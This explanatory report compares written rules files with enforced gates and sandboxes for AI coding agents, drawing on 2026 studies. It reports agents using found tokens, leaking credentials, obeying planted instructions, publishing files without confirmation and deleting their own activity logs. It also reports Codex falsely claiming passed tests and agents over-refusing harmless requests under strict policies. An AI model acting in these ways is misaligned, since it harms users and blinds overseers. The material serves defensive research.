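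A gate is a check that refuses or delays particular requests before they reach a service. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is one example. Stripping hidden comments from bug reports before an agent reads them is also an enforced limit, though it restricts what goes into the model rather than what the agent can do.

### How well agents follow written rules

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared the instructions in real projects with the code agents wrote for them. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but followed some consistently and others almost never. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested models with a regulation in their standing instructions. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, and benchmark scores didn't predict which models would comply.

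Dhuri cites one direct comparison, from ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

Instructions can also conflict. Codex's standing instructions include the line "keep going until the query is completely resolved". In a test described in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), Codex considered asking for confirmation before opening internal support files to anonymous download. It decided that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking, and published the change. In another run, the same model interpreted the same instruction as telling it to finish tasks, not to ignore safety, and stopped. A block on publishing enforced outside the model would have had the same effect in both runs, because it wouldn't depend on how the model interpreted its instructions.

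Written rules can work very well if they are complete and nobody is attacking the agent, as they did when Yang and colleagues added every relevant limit to users' requests. A general rules file can't be that specific, because a team writes it before knowing what each task will be.

### Four agents, a rules file and a gate

Dhuri wrote a one-page rules file for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran on a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small programs with no rules file, with the rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

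Three of the agents also faced four temptations to do something forbidden:

- A service refused a request, but a route marked "do not use" would have completed the job.
- The agent's token had expired or was for the wrong environment, but a more powerful token was in a nearby file, along with instructions for a destructive administrator's command.
- Text that the agent had to read told it to send its token to another address.
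- A file in the repository recommended an unknown software package for a job that didn't need one.

For these tests, the rules file also contained a rule about the relevant temptation. The first three tests involved requests to an imitation service. In some conditions, Dhuri put a gate in front of the service, a simple filter that refused any request on a fixed list and recorded the attempt.

This table shows how many runs included at least one forbidden request.

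| Temptation | No file, with gate | Rules file, with gate | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden route | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive command | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

Agents made forbidden requests in five of the 90 runs with the gate, all with OpenCode. They sent 11 such requests, seven of them in a single run, and the gate blocked them all. Without the gate, agents made forbidden requests in seven runs. The service refused the destructive requests in three of those runs. The requests in the other four got through, and in two of those four runs the agent gave away its token. The package test had no gate in any condition, and an agent added the package in one of 45 runs.

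The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, because Dhuri had written its list for exactly these requests. Agents attempted forbidden requests more often without the gate, but this doesn't show that the gate discouraged them, since an agent normally encountered it only after making such a request. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance.

An accident during the experiment is better evidence for broad limits. Dhuri had unintentionally left four AI companies' API keys where every agent could read them, and one OpenCode run printed all four. The gate's list would not have covered this, because nobody had foreseen it. But the agents ran in containers that could reach only the imitation service and their own model's provider, so the keys could not have been sent anywhere else.

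### Why the planned tests had no verdict

Dhuri published the hypotheses and the rules for judging them before the experiment. A verdict on any of the four temptations required at least 20 runs in each condition. Four agents on five repositories would have provided 20, but the prepaid credit for Gemini CLI ran out, leaving 15.

A more serious problem was that the script running the experiment always switched the gate on. Dhuri had meant to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without it. With the gate on, no forbidden request to the service could succeed, so the success rate was zero in both conditions. Dhuri discovered the mistake more than two weeks after the run and could compare only the agents' attempts.

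Attempts were so rare that even a flawless experiment of this size would probably have been inconclusive. If the true rates were the observed ones, 6.7% without the file and 4.4% with it, an experiment would need about 1,700 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

One result suggests that the file mattered. Without it, OpenCode used a token it had found in the repository in all five runs of the destructive-command test. With the file, which prohibited using credentials the agent hadn't been given for the task, OpenCode tried once to use an administrator's token from a backup file, but the gate refused the request, so no found token reached the service. The change is large, but it comes from five runs per condition with one agent, and it is one of a dozen secondary measures that Dhuri reports.

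The rules file also did some harm. One line required certain requests to include an idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request, such as a payment, from taking effect twice. Codex added this requirement where the task hadn't asked for it. Its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and its tests passed, although it had failed most of the hidden tests.

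Codex's reading was defensible because the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. A better-written line might have avoided the problem, but a team can't easily predict which line an agent will interpret unusually, and Codex's own tests didn't reveal the problem.

### What written warnings cost

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two written defences against malicious instructions in the error messages of a service the agent used. One was a general warning that tool output might be misleading or unsafe. The other was a strict policy prohibiting particular kinds of action, such as reading secrets, changing file permissions and deleting logs.

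They paired each of ten attacks with a similar harmless request. For example, they paired an attempt to install an attacker's login key with a request to install the team's own deployment key. They tested each model on every attack and harmless request 15 times under each defence.

| Defence | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
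| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Strict policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning did little to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strict policy stopped most attacks on both models but, treated as a detector, it had a false-alarm rate of 39% for Claude and 79% for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither model installed the harmless deployment key.

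Under the strict policy, GPT-5.4-mini still deleted records of its own activity in 53% of the attacks that asked for this, yet it never completed the matching harmless request to delete old cache files, so greater caution alone doesn't explain its behavior. The policy worked best where the attack was unusual. One type of attack told the agent to repeat a harmless step up to 100 times, and the policy prohibited such loops without prohibiting the step. Both models resisted every such attack and completed every matching harmless request.

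These figures may exaggerate how much a strict policy would interfere with ordinary work. Fu and colleagues chose harmless requests that resembled attacks and delivered them through a failing test instead of through the user. An agent may be behaving sensibly when it refuses to install a login key requested in an error message. The attack figures may also overstate how well the policy stops attacks, because the researchers wrote it knowing which attacks it had to stop.

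*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much less disruption to ordinary tasks. Adding security rules to the standing instructions of six models reduced the success rate of attempts to make agents run harmful code from 67.4% to 43.6%. The agents refused only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds, although the researchers didn't check whether the agents completed the rest. Rules written for a single known type of attack reduced the success rate to 14.5%. General rules did worse partly because they had to cover every type in the same amount of text.

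### What enforced limits cost

Enforced limits also interfere with legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running 12 models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies.

Under the open policy, agents had administrator rights and unrestricted network access. The second policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest policy also limited network access to 205 domains commonly used by developers, made most of the file system read-only, and blocked ways of regaining higher privileges. The operating system and a proxy enforced these limits, but the agents were not told about them, so a blocked action looked like an ordinary error.

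Every model did worse under the strictest policy, but the effects on success rate and cost varied. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase, 16%, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because the policy made seven of the tasks impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights caused most of that drop, reducing the rate to 66.9% on its own. The network and file limits lowered it by only another 1.8 points, although some of the writes they blocked would have failed without administrator rights anyway. This small additional drop is encouraging because those limits make it harder to send stolen data out or tamper with the machine.

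On the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 where the standard solution still worked, success barely changed. A company could therefore estimate how much a proposed policy would reduce success on its own work by testing known solutions under that policy before giving it to agents.

Blocked agents rarely gave up, and more often ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 records of GPT-5.6 Luna working on two tasks under the strictest policy, and attributed nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't download it. Developers would often want an agent to do this, but PocketOS's agent was also looking for a way past an obstacle when it found the token that let it delete the database. Blocking one route is therefore safer when the other routes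 an agent might try are also limited.

The policies may hamper agents less in a company that has adapted its projects to its own restrictions than they did in the study, because many Terminal-Bench tasks assume an open machine. Agents might also waste less effort if told about the limits. The study measured only how much the policies hampered agents, not how many attacks or accidents they would prevent. Accomplish AI, the researchers' employer, funded the study.

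### When a permitted action isn't wanted

Many written rules have no enforced equivalent. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and compared 870 likely security rules in them with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. The search missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and Yan didn't count controls that require a team to write its own code.

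"Never run npm publish" is easy to enforce, because a permission rule can block that command. "Never commit secrets" is harder, because the built-in controls match commands and file locations but don't inspect file contents, so a team would have to add a separate scanner. "Publish only when making a release" is also hard, because the command is the same every time, and a fixed rule that blocks it will also block legitimate releases.

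Enforced limits can restrict how much damage an agent does, but they don't prevent permitted actions that the user didn't want. An agent may need access to GitHub to save its work, but strangers can have projects there too, and Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let data leak out. Similarly, a sandbox that lets an agent edit the project folder also lets it delete a day's work there that hasn't been saved elsewhere.

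The agent, a permission checker or a person has to make that judgement instead. Claude Code lets users require their own approval for particular commands, such as sending code to a shared repository, even in auto mode. This makes sense for a few high-impact actions, but approval fatigue is likely to return if the list grows long. A delay like Railway's doesn't require anyone to judge the deletion in advance, but it helps only if somebody notices the mistake within 48 hours.
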